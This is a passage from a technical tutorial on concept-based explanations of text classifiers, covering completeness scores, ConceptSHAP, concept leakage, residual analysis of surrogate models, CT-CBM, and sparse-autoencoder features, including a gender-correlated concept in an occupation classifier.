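Here A_classifier is the classifier's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept values alone. A_concepts is estimated by training a small neural network to turn the concept values back into the classifier's internal activations, which the classifier's remaining layers then use to make a prediction. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on two equally common labels and the concepts allow 86%, the completeness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.9.

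Omitting one concept from the list can reduce the score to zero. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever an odd number of its concepts are present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. If the list omits any one of these concepts, the rest predict the answer no better than chance.

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to divide the credit among concepts. Their ConceptSHAP score for concept i, in a list of m concepts, is

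s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other concepts. This is the average gain in completeness from adding the concept, over all the orders in which one could build the list. Suppose complaints about the service alone give a completeness of 0.6, praise for the food alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.8. Complaints add 0.6 when they come first and 0.3 when they come second, so they score 0.45, and praise scores 0.35. An unlisted concept gets no score, and whatever it shares with complaints goes to complaints.

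### What a high score leaves open

Completeness compares predictions with the correct labels. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of texts, so predictions made from the concepts could reach a completeness of 1 while being wrong on entirely different texts from the classifier. If the classifier's own predictions replace the correct labels, the formula becomes much like the skill score used earlier for surrogates, and it can miss rare concepts in the same way.

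A complete list may also explain little. On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues reached a completeness of 0.97 with only four concepts, which they extracted from a classifier's activations on ten-word stretches. The most frequent words for two of the concepts included "worst", "awful" and "not", and a third concept had many words like "excellent" and "wonderful". A reader learns little from these concepts beyond the fact that the classifier relies on positive and negative wording.

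The score can also be high because the concept values contain more information than their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as a concept value carrying more information about the label than the true concept does.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to give the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5, but used only data without any 4s or 5s. Because both concepts were always absent, they could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network used the two probabilities to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A 9 may look slightly more like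 a 4 than a 3 does, and the probabilities reflect such differences.

Another experiment used artificial data in which the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive. The concept list deliberately named only two of them. Predicting the label from the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The model's own values for the same two concepts scored 0.999, because they also contained information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unnamed unit to the model for the missing concept didn't reliably help, since the unit often ended up representing something else.

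Graded scores from a language model could leak information in the same way, if the model scores a mild complaint higher in a furious review than in a cheerful one. Counts of yes-or-no judgements can't leak as much, but they can still leak some. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data.

Leakage is hard to notice because it usually improves the results. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes testing for it by predicting the label from concepts known to be irrelevant. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that the true concepts allow. A similar test for concept counts would have people count the concepts in a few hundred reviews. If the language model's counts reproduce the classifier's output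 much better than the people's do, either the language model's counts leak or the people counted carelessly.

### Inspecting the disagreements

In concept counting, the counts come from the text and don't depend on the classifier. An unlisted concept can therefore leave traces only in the weights and in the differences between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the differences are the better place to look. The search has five steps:

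1. Run the surrogate and the classifier on reviews that were not used to fit the surrogate, and subtract one output from the other.
2. Collect the reviews that the classifier scores much lower than the surrogate does, and separately those that it scores much higher. Check the counts in both piles for mistakes.
3. Show both piles and the current list to a person or a language model, and ask what else distinguishes them.
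4. Count each suggested concept in all the reviews, refit the surrogate, and keep the concept if the fit improves on fresh reviews.
5. Add and remove the concept in real reviews and see whether the classifier's output changes as the new weight predicts.

The delivery-app classifier from the previous section adds 1 point for each sentence of praise and subtracts 1 for each complaint and 2 for any mention of the app. In the harder version, the app usually appears with complaints, so a surrogate whose concept list omits the app gives complaints a weight of −1.8 instead of −1.

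| Type of review | Share of reviews | Classifier's score minus surrogate's |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and the app | 45% | −0.2 |
| Neither | 45% | +0.2 |
| The app without complaints | 5% | −1.8 |
| Complaints without the app | 5% | +1.8 |

Every review in the low pile mentions the app and none complains about the service, while every review in the high pile complains about the service and none mentions the app. Complaints are already on the list, so the app is the obvious candidate for the unlisted concept. Mixing the piles would hide this difference, because half of the mixed reviews would mention the app, the same share as in the whole collection.

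Checking the counts matters because annotation errors also cause large differences. If the annotator overlooks one of two complaints in a review that mentions the app, the difference is −2.0, larger than any the app causes.

All three weights must also be refitted together after the new concept is added, which gives the correct values of 1, −1 and −2. Keeping the old surrogate and fitting only the differences to the new concept gives the app a weight of −0.72, because the old weight for complaints already includes much of the app's influence.

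Inspecting the disagreements works especially well for rare concepts that decide the label. If a surrogate whose concept list omits food poisoning agrees with the classifier on 99.5% of 10,000 reviews, they disagree on 50, and in the earlier example all 50 mention food poisoning.

But this works only if the surrogate and the classifier disagree on some reviews. If every review with complaints mentioned the app and no other review did, the surrogate would match the classifier perfectly. Edited reviews can still show that a weight is wrong, but not which concept is missing.

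The third step depends on which concepts the person or language model proposes. Someone might propose "mentions cold food" instead of the app, and if the two usually occur together, that would also improve the fit. Only the fifth step can distinguish the two. Adebayo and colleagues' test for planted signals suits this step. A researcher adds a sentence about the app to reviews that the classifier labels positive, and counts how many it then labels negative. The same reviews with an unrelated sentence added serve as a comparison.

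Yeh and colleagues ran a similar test on their four film-review concepts. They appended five typical fragments of one concept to every test review and recorded the average score, where higher means more positive. The average was 0.516 with nothing appended. The two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, the two positive ones raised it to 0.594 and 0.678, and random sentences lowered it slightly to 0.498.

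*AnyBottle* automates much of the search. It adds the concepts that most reduce disagreement with the model it copies, and stops when they account for the remaining differences. If that model relies on a shortcut, the copy will too, as an explanation should. The search can find only concepts that it has already extracted from the model's activations.

### CT-CBM

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for a different sign that the list is too short. Their method, CT-CBM, turns a trained text classifier into a model that predicts through concepts, and compares this model with a version that can also use information from outside the list.

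1. A small language model notes the topics of each text. The method groups similar topics, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities", and records which groups are present in each text. It doesn't count how often they occur.
2. Each concept gets a score, the product of its importance to the classifier and how easily a simple rule can detect it from the classifier's activations.
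3. The list starts with a small set of high-scoring concepts that covers at least 99% of the training texts. To avoid near-duplicates, the method takes them from different groups of concepts that tend to occur together.
4. The method trains two models. One predicts from the listed concepts alone, and the other adds a residual connection, a direct path from the classifier's activations to the label.
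5. If the model without the connection performs at least 95% as well as the model with it, the search stops and the method discards the connection. Otherwise it adds more concepts and trains both models again.

CT-CBM's residual connection resembles MCCE's pseudo-concepts, since both represent whatever the concept list lacks. CT-CBM uses the connection to measure how much is missing and then removes it.

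The results below are for BERT. C3M is an earlier method that combines concepts from people with concepts from ChatGPT, and both methods used its annotations here. The last column is an F1 score for how well CT-CBM detects its own concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the original classifier | Accuracy of CT-CBM | Concepts, CT-CBM | Concepts, C3M | Concept detection, CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
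| News topics | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 41 | 74.5% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 63 | 92.9% |
| Legal provisions | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 78 | 80.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 57 | 62.3% |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 68 | 84.5% |

A list of 12 to 18 concepts is short enough for most people to use, and on four of the five datasets using it barely reduces accuracy. But on medical abstracts, the method stopped adding concepts, as if the list were complete, while the model was still six points less accurate than the original classifier. The stopping rule compares CT-CBM with a second version of itself, which may have lost accuracy too. A tolerance of 5% would also allow the list to omit a concept like food poisoning, because it affects only one review in 200.

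Leakage may make the lists look more complete than they are. When Bhan and colleagues used CT-CBM's own annotations for the news articles, concept detection fell to 52.1%, but the model still put 91.1% of the articles in the right category. If a model often gets the concepts wrong and still predicts the topic as well as the original classifier, its concept values probably carry other information about the topic.

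In one example from Bhan and colleagues, replacing the word "stock" with "man" in a business article changed the prediction to sport and the model's active concept from financial terms to "Acronyms/initials". They interpret this as the model misunderstanding a concept. It could equally mean that the unit labeled "Acronyms/initials" responds to something else that isn't on the concept list.

Comparing two models would also work for a post-hoc surrogate. The analyst would train two surrogates on the classifier's predictions, one using only the counts and the other using the counts plus the full text. In the harder delivery-app example, adding the full text would raise the explained variance from 92% to 100%. That gap shows that something is missing from the counts, but its size understates the resulting error, since the weight for complaints is off by 80%.

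### Features from the classifier's activations

In all these searches, someone has to think of the missing concept. An analyst with access to the classifier's internals can instead examine what the classifier has learned to represent. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the classifier's activations through a hidden layer in which only a few units can be active at once. This restriction makes each unit, usually called a feature, more likely to represent one thing.

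*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool based on this idea. The paper applies the tool to a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. The model represents each token by 768 numbers, which the autoencoder turns into 6,144 features, with at most eight active for any token. One feature responded to sports statistics, one to hostages and another to two Nintendo game systems.

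There are thousands of features, too many to examine by hand, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it tabulates the predicted topic against the correct one for the articles that activate the feature at least once. A user can then find features associated with science and technology articles that the classifier mislabels as business. An analyst looking for a concept missing from a surrogate could similarly rank features by how often they occur in the texts on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree.

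Five doctoral students each tried the tool for half an hour and mostly liked it, but some features made no sense to them or failed to respond to test sentences that should have caused an activation. The weaker activations were a particular problem. One feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were about international conflict in general. Another feature detected the Space Shuttle but also responded to people being "shuttled" somewhere. The tool's rankings count any activation, however weak, and Kerrigan and colleagues caution that these rankings show only correlation.

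*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, a method that trains an autoencoder together with a small classifier. The classifier learns to copy the original model's predictions from a few of the autoencoder's features, which pushes the information relevant to the classification into those features. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of texts. The features are graded scores for a whole text, not counts.

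They compared five ways of extracting 20 concepts. The table gives averages for BERT on four datasets.

| Method | Predictions unchanged when only the concepts remain | Predictions changed by removing an active concept | Similarity of texts that share a concept | Share of texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
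| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |

Independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, shows that completeness is not enough. It preserves nearly every prediction, but nobody could name its concepts, because each is active in every text and texts that share one are hardly more alike than random pairs. HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to change the predictions, finds concepts that influence them more than ClassifSAE's do, but they are less coherent. ClassifSAE's concepts are the easiest to name, judging by how similar the texts that share a concept are. This measure is only a proxy, because two texts can share a concept such as irony without being similar in meaning.

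ClassifSAE's 20 concepts are also incomplete, since they fail to reproduce 2.3% of BERT's predictions. A concept that decides 0.5% of labels could account for some of those failures, but training is unlikely to include it among the 20 because it affects so few predictions.

### The gender feature in an occupation classifier

In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) describe a search of this kind that found something an auditor would want to know. They trained BERT to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then used non-negative matrix factorisation, instead of an autoencoder, to find concepts in the biographies it classified as physicians'. They ranked these concepts by how much each contributed to the classifier's uncertainty.

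The top concept for uncertain predictions was known only as number 6. The passages that activated it contained female pronouns, but also "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". The dataset records each person's gender, so the researchers could check whether the concept was related to it. Number 6 had a correlation of 0.3 with gender, the highest of all the concepts.

They then removed the concept from BERT's activations and had it classify the biographies again. Some predictions changed, most notably for professors and chiropractors whom BERT had wrongly called physicians. Equalised odds, a fairness measure that compares error rates between men and women, improved by 0.0027. This is 39% of the 0.0069 improvement that would have come from correcting every person wrongly called a physician. Both numbers are small because physicians are just one of many occupations in the data.

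A correlation of 0.3 means that gender accounts for about 9% of the variation in the concept, so calling it "gender" would be misleading. Some of the improvement may come from whatever else the concept represents. Without the gender labels, the researchers would have had only the highlighted passages to interpret the concept, and another reader might have named it after medical specialists or company founders.

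The name matters because a surrogate needs a concept that an annotator can count. "Uses female pronouns" is easy to count but might cover only part of what activates feature 6. To test a name, an analyst can have an annotator apply it to new texts and check whether the marked texts are the ones that activate the feature. The analyst can then edit the texts, here by swapping the pronouns, to see whether the named concept changes the prediction. If the feature predicts the classifier's output better than the named concept does, the name doesn't cover all of the feature's influence.
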